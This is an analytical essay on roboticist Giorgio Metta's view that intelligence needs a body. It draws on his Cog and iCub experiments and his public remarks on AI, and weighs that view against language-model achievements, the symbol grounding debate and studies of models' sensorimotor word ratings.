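# Giorgio Metta's case that intelligence needs a body, and what it says about language models

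## Who is Giorgio Metta, and why would intelligence need a body?

Giorgio Metta is an Italian roboticist and the scientific director of the Italian Institute of Technology (IIT) in Genoa. He is best known for iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot that he and his colleagues built to help researchers study how thinking develops. Metta argues that intelligence needs a body that acts in the world, and he wants machines to learn from experience, much as children do. He formed this view well before large language models existed. These models have no body and learn mostly from text, and their success makes his view worth examining again.

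Metta has worked on this idea throughout his career. He studied electronic engineering at the University of Genoa and finished his doctorate there in 2000. *Babyrobot*, the book of his doctoral work, is a study of how movement and the senses develop together. Giulio Sandini, later a co-founder of the iCub project, supervised that work. Metta spent 2001 and 2002 as a postdoctoral researcher at the AI Lab of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), then went back to Genoa. He joined the Italian Institute of Technology (IIT) in 2006, became its deputy scientific director in 2016 and has led it since 2019. His official IIT biography, *Scientific Director*, still gives his research focus as designing machines that can learn from experience.

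### Bodies, words and text

Embodied cognition is the view that thinking depends on having a body and on that body's interaction with its surroundings. In *The RobotCub Approach to the Development of Cognition*, Metta, Vernon and Sandini contrast it with the older view of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI, that intelligence consists in manipulating symbols according to rules. In the older view, it matters little what manipulates the symbols. Metta and his co-authors adapt their definition from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, and define cognition as the work a system does to preserve its own organisation when its surroundings disturb it. They summarise this as "cognition is effective action". Even a living cell meets this definition, because it responds to disturbances with the right chemical reactions.

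Grounding is the link between a word or symbol and the thing in the world that it is about. A dictionary explains words with other words, so a reader who knew none of them could never learn from it what a ball is. Children have another way to learn words. Scientific American's *Intelligent Machines That Learn Like Children* describes a 2015 study in which the roboticist Angelo Cangelosi, the psychologist Linda Smith and their colleagues taught an iCub the names of a ball and a cup. They repeatedly placed the objects to the robot's left or right, so that its software came to associate each object with the movement needed to look at it, and then they added the names. The robot learned the names better when each object stayed in one place, because its posture helped it connect the name to the object. Sixteen-month-old toddlers showed a similar pattern.

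A large language model learns very differently. It is a neural network, in effect a huge set of adjustable numbers, that developers train on an enormous amount of text. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers to raise the probability of the piece that actually came next. Developers then train the model further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Many current models also take in images, but they learn about balls mostly from what people wrote about them, and never by dropping one.

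Metta stated his side of this contrast long before it had practical importance. In *From biology to robots*, the abstract of a talk that Microsoft Research (2009) hosted on the iCub project, he complained that researchers had until recently studied mental processes mainly through abstract theories, mathematical models and "disembodied artificial intelligence". By then, he wrote, it was clear that the mind is "strongly entwined" with the body's physical form and with how the body interacts with its surroundings. The study of intelligence therefore increasingly depended, in his view, on physical bodies and ultimately on humanoid robots.

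This claim is as much about how to do research as it is about minds, and "entwined" is weaker than "inseparable". Someone could accept everything in the abstract and still think that some other sort of intelligence might not need a body.

### What a poke can teach

Metta's best argument that acting can teach things that looking can't is an experiment he ran at MIT with Paul Fitzpatrick. They used Cog, a humanoid robot with a head, a torso and two arms but no legs. *Early Integration of Vision and Manipulation* (Metta and Fitzpatrick, 2002), which *Adaptive Behavior* published in 2003, begins with an old problem in machine vision. A camera image is a grid of coloured dots, and nothing in it marks where one object stops and the next begins. Their example is a cube on a table. An edge of the cube happens to line up with an edge of the table, their colours are similar, and the cube has a dark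 square on its surface. One picture may not show whether the square is a separate object or whether the cube is part of the table, but pushing the cube usually will.

Before Cog could push anything usefully, its software had to find the robot's arm in the camera image. Cog moved the arm back and forth while the software measured optic flow, the pattern of movement across the image, and looked for flow that changed direction in time with the arm. A person walking past also produces movement, but not in step with the robot's motors, and each reversal of the arm made a chance match less likely. Coarse measurements, on a 16-by-16 grid at 15 frames a second, were enough. Waving the arm to find it each time would have slowed every reach, so in about twenty minutes of practice the robot also built a table that predicts from the joint angles where the arm will appear in the image.

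The reaching rule was simpler still. Two angles describe where the robot's gaze points, pan (θ) and tilt (φ), and the target position of each of the arm's six joints is a weighted sum of the two:

q̂ᵢ = aᵢ₁θ + aᵢ₂φ, for i = 1, …, 6.

That makes twelve weights, which Metta and Fitzpatrick estimated from a small number of examples. A rule this crude worked only because all the targets lay within a small region of a flat table.

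The robot then reaches out to poke a target, stopping if its arm runs into something. If the arm meets nothing, it sweeps gently around the spot. The head stays still throughout, so any difference between one frame and the next means that something in the scene has moved. Until contact, the only movement the robot causes there is that of its arm, which ends in a simple flipper instead of a hand. On contact, a new patch of the image starts to move right beside the flipper. The software, which has been tracking the flipper, subtracts it and discards any movement not connected to the flipper. This leaves the object, with an outline that follows its physical boundary.

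In one demonstration, a yellow toy car stood on a yellow table, and its edges were hard to see even in an enlarged image. The robot distinguished the car from the table with a single tap. This method can't detect objects too heavy for the robot to move, but that matters little because the robot couldn't have handled them anyway. Liquids, floppy things and tangled heaps give muddled results. Metta and Fitzpatrick count that in the method's favour, because it is unclear what "the object" is in a tangled heap.

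The robot learned how things roll by poking them repeatedly. Its training set had about 100 pokes each for a cube, a toy car, an orange juice bottle and a ball. Each time, the robot randomly chose one of four movements: pulling the object in, tapping it from the side, pushing it away or slapping it with the back of the flipper. The software sorted the cut-out images by colour, counting a mostly yellow patch as the car. When a young child wandered by during data collection and got the robot to poke his baseball cap, the software mistakenly grouped the cap with the ball.

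After each contact, the software tracked the object for 12 frames and compared its direction of travel with its long axis. The toy car tended to roll along its long axis, and the bottle tended to roll perpendicular to it. A ball has no long axis and rolls in any direction, and a cube doesn't roll.

For the test, Metta and Fitzpatrick used only the car and the bottle, since the other two objects gave the robot no axis to aim by. The robot had to recognise the object, estimate its orientation (with an error of 10 to 25 degrees, depending on the object) and choose the poke most likely to set it rolling. It made 15 mistakes in 100 trials, 12 from imprecise control of the arm and 3 from misjudging the object's orientation. Metta and Fitzpatrick reasonably describe this as a simple qualitative test.

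They also used the same data to interpret people's actions. When a person poked the bottle, the software identified which of the robot's own four pokes would have moved it that way. Later someone put the bottle down at a different angle, and Cog switched to another poke that would produce the same kind of roll. When the person hit the car against its natural rolling direction, Cog copied that too. Metta and Fitzpatrick compare this to mirror neurons, cells in the monkey brain that fire both when the animal grasps an object and when it watches someone else do so.

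Their claims for the experiment are modest. Their working hypothesis is that an agent that has to develop its categories on its own needs action to recognise objects. They concede that standard supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples a person has prepared, needs no action, because the person has already separated the objects by hand. They also concede that an experienced adult can interpret a scene without touching anything. They say they have given "a simple existence proof" that a robot can learn to separate, recognise and locate objects without knowing beforehand what any of them look like.

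Metta and Fitzpatrick's existence proof shows that a robot can learn by acting, but not that this is the only way, and they did not run a second robot that learned only by watching. They give two reasons to expect that such a robot would have done worse. A robot that watches someone else has no exact start time for the movement, so it will make more false detections. It also gets no information about which of its own motor commands would produce the effect. The second reason will hold up better as technology improves. More video and better software can fix the timing, but no amount of video of other people records what this robot's arm does when its motors turn.

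### A robot the size of a child

Cog had a flipper and no sense of touch, but the next robot Metta built had hands and, eventually, skin. According to the Italian Institute of Technology, he, Sandini and David Vernon had the idea in 2004 for a common platform for research on embodied AI, meaning AI that senses and acts through a physical body. The European Commission funded it through a project called RobotCub, which ran for 65 months.

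In *The iCub humanoid robot*, Metta, Natale and colleagues (2010) describe a robot the size of a three- or four-year-old child, about a metre tall and weighing 22 kilograms. It has 53 degrees of freedom, meaning 53 ways its parts can move. Forty-one are in the upper body: seven in each arm, nine in each hand, six in the head and eyes, and three at the waist. The two hands together have more degrees of freedom than the two legs because the team wanted a robot that learned by handling things. At first they designed the legs only for crawling and sitting.

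iCub has cameras, microphones, gyroscopes, accelerometers and sensors that measure force in the limbs. In a 2015 lecture at MIT, Metta said the team had decided against lasers and ultrasound, which might have been useful to an engineer, and kept to human-like senses.

The skin took longer and was still under development in 2010. Metta recalled in the lecture that the team had thought the problem trivial and then spent three years on it. They could not simply copy a phone's touchscreen, which is flat and registers only things that conduct electricity. *iCub* (Natale, Bartolozzi and colleagues, 2017) describes a skin made of small triangles, each with ten sensors, that join into a flexible mesh around the robot's body. Each sensor has a soft layer between a conducting plate and a conducting cover. Pressure from any material squeezes the soft layer and changes the electrical reading. The 2015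 version had about 4,000 sensors. By March 2024, when MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences announced another of Metta's talks, iCub could also walk, and its builders had made more than 50 of the robots.

Metta and colleagues modelled their robot on a child, although an arm on wheels would have been cheaper and would have broken less often. They argue that the abilities to perceive, categorise and understand "cannot arise from pre-compiled software routines", so a robot has to develop them, as infants do. For them, knowing an environment means understanding what one's actions lead to, for instance that a glass breaks when it falls on the floor. Mistakes are therefore useful to a learner, though not to a factory machine, because a learner that makes none has stopped exploring.

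Newborns already have muscles that work in coordinated groups, some early grasp of objects and people, and motives to explore and seek company. The team used studies of infants to decide which of these starting points the robot should have. Researchers can also test a child-like robot the way a developmental psychologist tests a baby. In the 2015 lecture, Metta gave a looser reason, referring to the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks. He said that developing intelligence in a human-shaped robot "may give an intelligence that is also comparable to humans".

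iCub carried the poking idea further. The researchers gave it balls and boxes of several sizes and colours, and it could grasp, tap or touch them. From the results the software learned a Bayesian network, a diagram of which things influence which, with probabilities attached. Shape turned out to affect how an object moves after a tap, since boxes don't roll. Colour made no difference. Size mattered because the robot could not grasp the biggest objects. The network works in more than one direction: from an object and an action it predicts the effect, and from an object and a desired effect it picks the action. What the robot ends up with is a record of what *it* can do with these things, and a robot with larger hands would have learned a different one.

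Metta has never insisted that a robot learn everything this way. By 2015 iCub learned to recognise objects when a person showed them to it and named them, and its software relied on an off-the-shelf neural network for vision. The body still helped somewhat, because the robot could watch an object for several seconds instead of judging from one frame, and recognition improved the longer it watched. In Bologna Business School's *A dialogue with Giorgio Metta* (2016), he was asked how R1 learned, a cheaper humanoid for the home with a planned cost of about 10,000 euros. He replied, "A few skills are learnt through direct experience and others are pre-set." R1 could recognise objects only after a training stage in which people showed them to it, and it needed an app to make coffee. This doesn't count against Metta, since a household product can hardly go through an infancy first, but it does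 mean that he treated learning from experience as a matter of degree.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who say that intelligence needs a body can mean different things, and evidence for one claim is often not evidence for another. The strongest is the **necessity claim**, that nothing without a body can be intelligent. The **grounding claim** is that a system without senses and action cannot fully understand what words about the world mean, though it might still be very good at algebra. The **physical-skill claim** is that competence in the physical world has to be learned from physical interaction. Someone can accept this last claim without having a view on whether a computer program can write a good essay.

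The poking experiment is mainly relevant to the physical-skill claim. Cog learned a modest physical skill by poking each object about 100 times, without anyone labelling the pictures. But the claim is that such skill "has to" come from physical interaction, and the only support for that in the experiment is the argument that watching others leaves out the robot's own motor commands. This is a decent reason for a robot to get some practice with its own arm, but it doesn't yet show that most of what a robot needs must come from practice.

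The experiment offers very little evidence about grounding because it involved no words. Cog linked a patch of colour to a way of rolling, but never to a name. The study with the ball and the cup is more relevant, but it showed only that a body makes a word easier to learn, and the word may still be learnable without one.

The experiment shows that a robot benefits from having an arm, but it does not test what a system without arms can do, so it leaves open whether intelligence needs a body. Metta's early work leans towards that claim on theoretical grounds. In the 2010 paper, Metta and colleagues adopt an approach on which development, through interaction with the environment, is "the only possible solution" to acquiring knowledge. In the RobotCub paper, they describe cognition as the work of preserving oneself against one's surroundings, which excludes by definition a program with nothing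 to preserve. Yet in *A Survey of Artificial Cognitive Systems* (2007), the same three researchers, Vernon, Metta and Sandini, characterise cognitive systems by behaviour that is adaptive, anticipatory and directed at goals. That description does not mention a body, so experiments can test whether a system without one meets it.

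## What has Metta said about language models and generative AI?

Metta has said much more about the uses of AI than about the nature of language models. He has praised them as tools for programmers, and he wants AI to learn from experience. But there is no known statement by him, in Italian or English, that language models lack grounding. He may well have made one, since some of his recent remarks are available only in recordings or behind a paywall. For now, anyone citing him as a critic of ChatGPT has to infer the criticism from his robotics.

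### Before ChatGPT

In June 2016, a year before Google researchers published the transformer design behind today's language models, Bologna Business School asked Metta what he would say to people who fear a future invaded by robots. He replied that a machine can read 30,000 articles in a very short time but "can't create logical and creative links, that only humans can do". He attributed this human ability to intuition and other subtle processes, which he thought researchers were still far from building into a robot. He wasn't worried about jobs either, because he expected an ageing population to leave gaps in the workforce that robots could fill. He said robots could also take over work that is dangerous or nobody wants.

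Metta was describing robots, which have bodies, when he said that intuition was missing. The remark therefore supports neither the necessity claim nor the grounding claim, and if anything, it suggests that he thought a body was not enough. It also has nothing to do with physical skill. It could be mistaken for an early warning about language models because their critics describe them as machines that have read everything and understood nothing.

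The remark was fair about the machines of 2016, but it is harder to defend now. Language models routinely connect ideas from different documents, sometimes in ways nobody had thought of. Anyone who still says "only humans" can do this needs a stricter definition of a creative link, and Metta didn't give one.

His next substantial comment came about three years into his term as director, in *The future that will soon be here*, an interview published by IIT itself. The interview is undated, but Metta mentions the war in Ukraine and says the then-serving minister for ecological transition helped build IIT. It therefore probably dates from 2022, before Italy's government changed in October and OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November.

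When an interviewer asked for a realistic account of AI, Metta answered that "much is said – perhaps too much" about it. He found the idea of rebuilding human intelligence in a machine fascinating, but said the reality was different. He described AI as "just a set of methods" for analysing data, which give some structure to what would otherwise be, for us, a mass of figures "without form or meaning".

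Metta then said that scientists call AI a kind of new electricity because it will be everywhere. Some people, he added, believe that solving intelligence will let us solve any other problem, and others would rather turn today's AI into a proper branch of engineering. He himself was interested in how AI would change science. Neuroscientists hope to record thousands of brain cells at once, and biologists already collect a bewildering amount of molecular data on each patient, far too much to analyze by hand. Experiments have to produce the data, he said, and computational science has to help explain the connections.

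Metta was now relying on machines for part of the work he had reserved for people in 2016, when he held that machines couldn't make connections. He could reply that finding a pattern in measurements is not the creative link he had in mind, and that may be right.

Metta didn't mention language in the answer where he said "just a set of methods", although the phrase sounds like a put-down of chatbots. The description also fits the software inside iCub, which analyses data from cameras and skin sensors. If being a set of methods for handling data rules out intelligence, it rules out iCub's too. The remark therefore can't support any claim about what a body adds, and is best taken as a complaint about hype.

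### The essay in AB Review

Metta discusses conversational models most fully in *Il ruolo dell’intelligenza artificiale in un mondo di tecnologie convergenti* ("The role of artificial intelligence in a world of converging technologies"), an essay for AB Review, a magazine of Allianz Bank. He considers the idea that computing, materials science, neuroscience and genetics are merging into a single kind of engineering. He uses "artificial intelligence" for everything from rule-based programs and optimisation to neural networks.

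The essay is undated. Metta writes that people have "recently" begun to talk about foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that developers use to build specialised applications. Stanford researchers introduced the term in August 2021, so he wrote the essay after that, but it could have been before or after ChatGPT's release.

He describes foundation models as having hundreds of billions of parameters (adjustable numbers) and learning semi-automatically from vast quantities of data to do things like hold a conversation. He is excited that they can write code. For example, a programmer can ask in ordinary language for a scatter plot of two variables, and the AI writes the code and adds it to the program. The programmer no longer has to worry about details, because the AI checks them continuously. Metta cites an estimate that this makes programmers 30% faster on average, and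 asks readers to imagine what that is worth to a company. He calls this the "profound meaning" of modern AI engineering.

Metta doesn't say where his figure of 30% for time saved comes from. It dates from when models supplied a few lines of code on request, and they now write whole programs. A programmer can get a correct plot from a model whether or not the model understands what its points represent, so the example doesn't support either side of the argument about grounding.

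The most sceptical line in the essay is about chemistry, not language models. Researchers had trained graph neural networks, which work on data arranged as points and links, to plan how to make new materials. The networks learned from records of earlier syntheses, which listed the reagents and catalysts, the order in which they were added, the physical conditions, and the yield. According to Metta, they were about 10% more efficient and reliable than a human chemist. He adds that they certainly don't invent anything new "in the strict sense", but that they are very good at a job that would take a person a lot of time.

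Metta doesn't explain what would count as strict invention. A network that joins known steps into a route nobody has used has produced something new in one reasonable sense. Human chemists also build most of their routes from known reactions, so a standard that excludes the network may exclude much of human chemistry too. Metta also doesn't attribute the shortfall to the network's lack of a body, although this would have been a natural place to do so.

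Later in the essay, Metta imagines labelling everything that many laboratories do over several years, training more sophisticated models on it, and linking those models to basic physics and to what chemists already know. Someone then has to try out what the AI suggests and probably refine the conditions, so he proposes turning the laboratory itself into a robot. This is the part of the essay closest to his robotics work. It resembles the poking experiment, in which Cog learned how a toy car rolls by hitting it and recording what happened.

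Metta proposes the robot laboratory to improve accuracy, though, and doesn't say that a network must handle chemicals to understand chemistry. The proposal modestly supports the physical-skill claim, since records of past reactions may not be enough to predict a new one and somebody has to run the experiment. But the system that plans the experiment doesn't have to carry it out, since a chemist in another city could do that and send back the results.

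He is just as hopeful about medicine. Implanted electrodes may one day record hundreds of thousands of neurons, he writes, and only AI could analyse signals on that scale. Existing medicines can block about a thousand of roughly 22,000 protein-coding genes, and he thinks computer analysis could greatly extend the list. At the end he says AI is "certainly" becoming the new electricity, a comparison he had credited to others in the IIT interview. He calls it "the force that can change the course of this century for the better" and hopes for more and more of it working alongside human intelligence. He doesn't mention children or learning through a body in the essay.

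### What he has said since

In November 2023, a year after ChatGPT appeared, Metta (2023) wrote in a memorandum to the Italian parliament, *L’Intelligenza Artificiale (IA) per il Sistema Produttivo Italiano*, that AI was a transformative force in the economy.

Metta's colleague Alessandra Sciutti, who leads a unit at IIT that studies how people and robots interact, has been more direct about chatbots. At the RomeCup, an event for schools, she said that a chatbot that seems to speak better than we do is "an illusion" (Sciutti, 2025, *Beyond the illusion of intelligence*). She called it an "alien" intelligence that looks like ours and behaves unpredictably, and she attributed its hallucinations, false statements presented as fact, to that difference. Her main complaint was that current models need millions of examples, whereas a child who has seen one turtle will recognise the next one in a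 book or as a toy.

The turtle example is less decisive than it looks, because a child who sees a turtle for the first time has already spent years looking at animals, pictures and toys. The fair comparison is with a trained model, which can often learn a new word or category from a single example. Sciutti's point about the total amount of data is stronger, because a child learns to talk from far fewer words than a language model does. But that doesn't show that the child's body accounts for the difference.

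These are Sciutti's views, and working at the same institute is not a good reason to attribute them to Metta. They also don't amount to the claim that intelligence needs a body. Sciutti told the moderator that there is no single definition of intelligence and that these tools are "a different form" of it, and calling them a form of intelligence contradicts that claim.

Metta's clearest recent statement is the headline "AI must learn from experience, as children do", from *Giorgio Metta* (2026), an interview by the journalist Simone Cosimi that Sky TG24 published on 17 June 2026. The summary lists the other subjects as cooperation between people and machines, the future of robotics, and investment in Europe, which he worries could lose the technological race. The rest of the interview is available only to subscribers.

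The "must" in the headline could mean three things. Metta might mean that AI has to learn from experience to be any good at handling objects, which is the physical-skill claim, and his experiments give that some support. He might also mean that AI needs experience to know what words are about, or that without it AI would not be intelligent at all. The physical-skill reading is the safest given his career, but the mention of children suggests he may mean something more ambitious, because the iCub team copied children to study how understanding develops.

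"Experience" is not a precise word here either. Developers already train language models partly by trial and error. A model tries to fix a faulty program, a computer runs the result, and the training procedure reinforces the attempts that worked. The model learns from the consequences of its own actions, as Metta wanted iCub to do, although it has never touched anything. Metta could correctly reply that children don't learn this way, but his argument would then depend on the body or on how children develop, and "learn from experience" would not be enough to express it.

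His other appearances in 2026 were mostly about robots. On 29 August the newspaper site Quotidiano.net published a video interview with him about where humanoid robots are heading. According to the summary by the news aggregator Zazoom, *Dove sta andando la robotica umanoide?* (2026), he stressed better movement and perception, and the need to combine advanced sensors with AI algorithms to make robots more autonomous and adaptable. The wording is the aggregator's, so it is weak evidence of what he said. If the summary is accurate, these remarks were about what robots need from AI and don't bear on his claim that intelligence needs a body.

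In October he directed Orizzonti Digitali, a four-day forum on AI in Perugia and Terni, whose theme was "the era of co-intelligence". Umbria 24's *Perugia, «Orizzonti digitali» chiude triplicando le presenze* (2026) put attendance at more than 5,000, over three times that of the previous edition. In the announcement, covered in Aise's *orizzonti digitali*, Metta said that understanding how AI works, what it produces and who is responsible for it is "essential" to deciding how to use it. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't depend on any view about whether intelligence needs a body. On 12 November he was the guest on Radio Radicale's *Oggi futuro* (2026), in an episode on intelligent robots and embodied AI in the years up to 2050.

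### A useful tool and a doubtful model of the mind

Nothing in these statements suggests that ChatGPT changed Metta's mind. Before it appeared, he wanted machines to learn from experience, and he still does. In his later statements he doesn't repeat his flat assertion that only humans can make logical and creative links, but he hasn't withdrawn it. His warmth about foundation models may not be a reaction to ChatGPT, since the essay in which he expresses it could be older. He also wrote that essay for a bank's magazine, where a long passage on infant development would have been out of place.

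His enthusiasm is also compatible with his doubts. Comparing AI to electricity does not imply that it has a mind, and nearly everything Metta praises is work that people are too slow to do by hand, such as sorting measurements or writing routine code. A laboratory can depend completely on such software even if its director believes we can learn little from it about how a child comes to understand the world. He can even put the same software into a robot, as the iCub team did with an off-the-shelf neural network for vision.

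In 2016 Metta doubted what machines could do, and a doubt like that is refuted as soon as a machine does it. His remark that the chemistry networks invent nothing new could be refuted the same way. The doubt in his iCub papers is about how understanding comes about. A capable chatbot doesn't refute that so easily, because someone can always answer that the chatbot got its results another way. But this second doubt is also much harder to test, and Metta has not said publicly what a language model would have to do to persuade him that he was wrong.

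## Do the successes of language models refute the claim that intelligence needs a body?

Other researchers have argued at length about what language models prove, mostly without mentioning Metta. The models' successes cast serious doubt on the necessity claim. The grounding claim remains plausible, but in a weaker form than its defenders usually want. The physical-skill claim holds up fairly well, although robots now get much of their knowledge from the internet.

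### A proof without a body

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for numbers s greater than 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and which mathematicians extend to nearly all complex numbers. The function equals zero at every negative even number. Riemann's hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. Their position governs how irregularly the prime numbers occur, which is why so many people spent so long on the problem.

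The proof is a good test of the necessity claim because a computer can check every step, so nobody has to judge whether it sounds right. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that makes such checks possible. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The statement of the hypothesis came from a shared library that experts had already vetted. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved that exact statement, and several separately written programs accepted the proof. Rubinstein (2026) ran his own check in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* and found that the result depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. The common complaint that language models produce fluent text that may be false therefore doesn't apply to this proof.

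A defender of the necessity claim could object that Claude worked with a human, who has a body. Alpöge says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). But mathematicians aren't usually considered less intelligent for working with a colleague.

Claude learned from text written by people with bodies. Intelligence may well have had to begin in bodies, and language models may have acquired it through our writing. But that is a claim about where intelligence came from, and it implies that something without a body can now have it.

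### Can a definition keep the machines out?

Nine months before the proof, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argued in a *Nature* comment that AI already had human-level intelligence. Johnson, writing for the university, describes their three tiers of evidence. The lowest is adequate conversation. The next is expert performance, such as an olympiad gold medal and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few people achieve. Chen and his colleagues argued that the best models had reached the first two tiers. The Riemann proof is a plausible example of the third, at least within mathematics.

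They also discuss the body, in a passage that a reader quotes beneath Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. They write that requiring a body reflects "an anthropocentric bias", because we would credit intelligence to a disembodied alien who spoke to us by radio, or to a brain in a vat. They add that the physicist Stephen Hawking was no less intelligent for communicating almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

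Hawking is a poor example because he could walk as a child and could see and hear all his life. His case shows that intelligence can survive the loss of movement, not that it can develop without a body. The alien is a better example, but our intuitions about aliens aren't strong evidence. In the same discussion, the philosopher Tim Maudlin argues that what we infer from behaviour should depend on what else we know. If people had spent years making things that look like fruit, we would be right to stop judging fruit at a glance. He adds that a big enough look-up table could pass any typed test without being intelligent.

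Maudlin's argument is stronger when applied to conversation than to mathematics. Unlike fake fruit, which isn't fruit, an imitation of a proof that passes every check is a proof. Also, a look-up table can contain only answers that somebody already has, and in this case nobody had the answer.

Another commenter, Daniel Story, points out an inconsistency. Chen and his co-authors start from the idea that general intelligence means being able to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, but they set aside the tasks that involve movement when they respond to the objection about bodies. Anyone who thinks that controlling a hand is a cognitive task can therefore deny that a chatbot has *general* intelligence without begging the question.

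Tan and Jaiswal took roughly this route in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment* (2023). They argued that most discerning researchers would remain unconvinced until an AI had successfully run a robot in uncontrolled, real surroundings for a long time. They also conceded that many individual intellectual abilities need no body. That leaves the claim that a system that can't act physically can't do everything people do, which is true but much weaker than the claim that the system isn't intelligent.

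*Nature* published replies to the comment, and neither of the two discussed here bases its argument on bodies. In *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) objects to treating people and language models as two black boxes to be judged by their output. He argues that we don't fully know how human minds work, so we have no explanation other than intelligence for clever human behaviour. But we do know that language models work by optimising the prediction of the next piece of text. In his view, that mechanism already explains their behaviour, so there is no need to explain it by intelligence as well. To change his mind, someone would have to show behaviour that the mechanism can't fully account for.

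Vannacci's rule sets a test that nothing could pass, since every physical system's behaviour has some mechanism behind it. If neuroscientists ever fully described the mechanism behind ours, the rule would seem to imply that we aren't intelligent. Saying that a language model "predicts text" describes what its training rewarded, but doesn't explain how it found a proof. Similarly, evolution rewarded our ancestors for leaving descendants, but that doesn't explain how Riemann did mathematics.

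The stronger reply comes from Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their letter, they say that general intelligence has always meant flexible and reliable competence in unfamiliar situations. They argue that language models lack lasting goals, are too confident when evidence is thin, and depend on people to set their tasks and check their work. They also dismissed earlier AI solutions to open problems as rapid search and recombination of known techniques, but they wrote that before the Riemann proof, which would be hard to dismiss in the same way. One proof doesn't answer their separate complaints about reliability. But an unreliable system might need better training or a better memory, and it isn't obvious why it would need a body.

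One can also save the necessity claim by defining "body" very broadly. In *A Call for Embodied AI*, Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024) called embodied AI the necessary next step towards general intelligence. They counted anything that perceives, acts on, learns from and adapts to its surroundings as embodied, including an intelligent router in a telephone network. They thought the language models of the time were too static to qualify, but they expected future personal assistants to be embodied "within a symbolic realm". If that counts as embodiment, intelligence may need a body, but the body doesn't have to be a robot.

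A fair definition has to name a testable ability that bodiless systems lack. Metta and his co-authors have used two definitions of cognition. Only the one based on behaviour allows such a test, and a system that pursues a proof and abandons approaches that fail seems to meet it. Physical competence is still a good candidate for an ability that bodiless systems lack, but it is hard to think of one in abstract reasoning.

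### What the words are about

Number theory is unusually well suited to a machine without senses, because numbers cannot be seen, touched or smelled. The grounding claim is about words like "ball", so the Riemann proof is little evidence against it.

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave the classic statement of this worry in 1990 and called it the symbol grounding problem. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) retell his thought experiment in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. A system that knows no language tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, but each definition leads only to more strings of shapes. Harnad argued that programs that only manipulate symbols have the same problem, and that any meaning in their output comes from the people who read it.

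Harnad proposed a solution to the problem, which *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) summarises. The senses produce copies of what reaches them, and the system reduces these copies to the features that separate one category from another. These categories ground a basic set of symbols. All other symbols can then come from "symbol composition alone". For example, someone who has seen horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from a sentence.

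This requirement is weaker than the one many defenders of embodiment set, because only some words need a direct tie to the senses. A model trained on captioned photographs arguably has a few such ties.

Coelho Mollo and Millière go further and argue that a text-only model can do without them. They distinguish five things that people call grounding, and say that Harnad's problem is about reference, the relation between a representation and the particular thing it is about. Reference depends on the right kind of causal history. They think some language models have such a history, especially those that developers have trained further with human feedback. On their view, a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. They add that this doesn't show that the models understand anything.

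They seem to be right about reference. Most of us can talk about Julius Caesar without having met him, because a long chain of other people's words connects us to him. But the grounding claim is about *fully* understanding words, and a person who has only read about cinnamon lacks part of that understanding, even if their word "cinnamon" refers to the spice.

### Rating a flower

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, tried to measure what language models lack. They used two collections of ratings, one from 829 people and the other from 3,500, and analysed about 4,442 words that appear in both. The ratings covered seven features that don't refer directly to the senses, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. They also covered how much people experience what each word refers to through six senses,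 including the sense of the body's interior, and through actions of five parts of the body. Xu and colleagues put the same questions to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini, four times each.

They then tested whether a model resembled an individual person less than two people resemble each other. For features outside the senses, they found no evidence that it did in 16 of 28 comparisons. The same was true of 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement, and all six of these involved GPT-4. GPT-4's averaged ratings were still fairly close to people's on these bodily features. On a scale where 1 means that the model ranks words exactly as people do, it scored 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for use of the hands and arms, compared with 0.93 for pleasantness.

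Training on images seemed to help. GPT-4 and Gemini had learned from pictures as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned from text only. The newer models tended to improve more on features that were more closely related to vision. This relationship accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5, and about 26% of the variation in Gemini's over PaLM. The newer models also improved on touch, which suggests that a system can learn something about how things feel from how they look.

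GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in much more than pictures, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of pictures. Xu and colleagues also report that a later model, DeepSeek-V3, performed about as well as GPT-4. This weakens the idea that pictures made the difference, because DeepSeek-V3 learned from text alone.

A deeper difficulty is that the test measures how well a model predicts people's reports. At first the models kept answering that they had no body and couldn't experience anything, so Xu and colleagues asked instead how much *human beings* experience each thing. A good score therefore wouldn't prove that a model grasps what a flower smells like. The poor results on movement might only mean that people seldom write about which muscles they use, as the researchers themselves suggest.

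The OpenAI ratings date from mid-2023. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested 21 newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one test the models rated 751 nouns on 14 features, such as colour, touch, movement and emotion. Larger models did better, and the best model's ratings had a correlation of about 0.76 with people's, compared with an estimated ceiling of 0.89 for agreement between groups of people.

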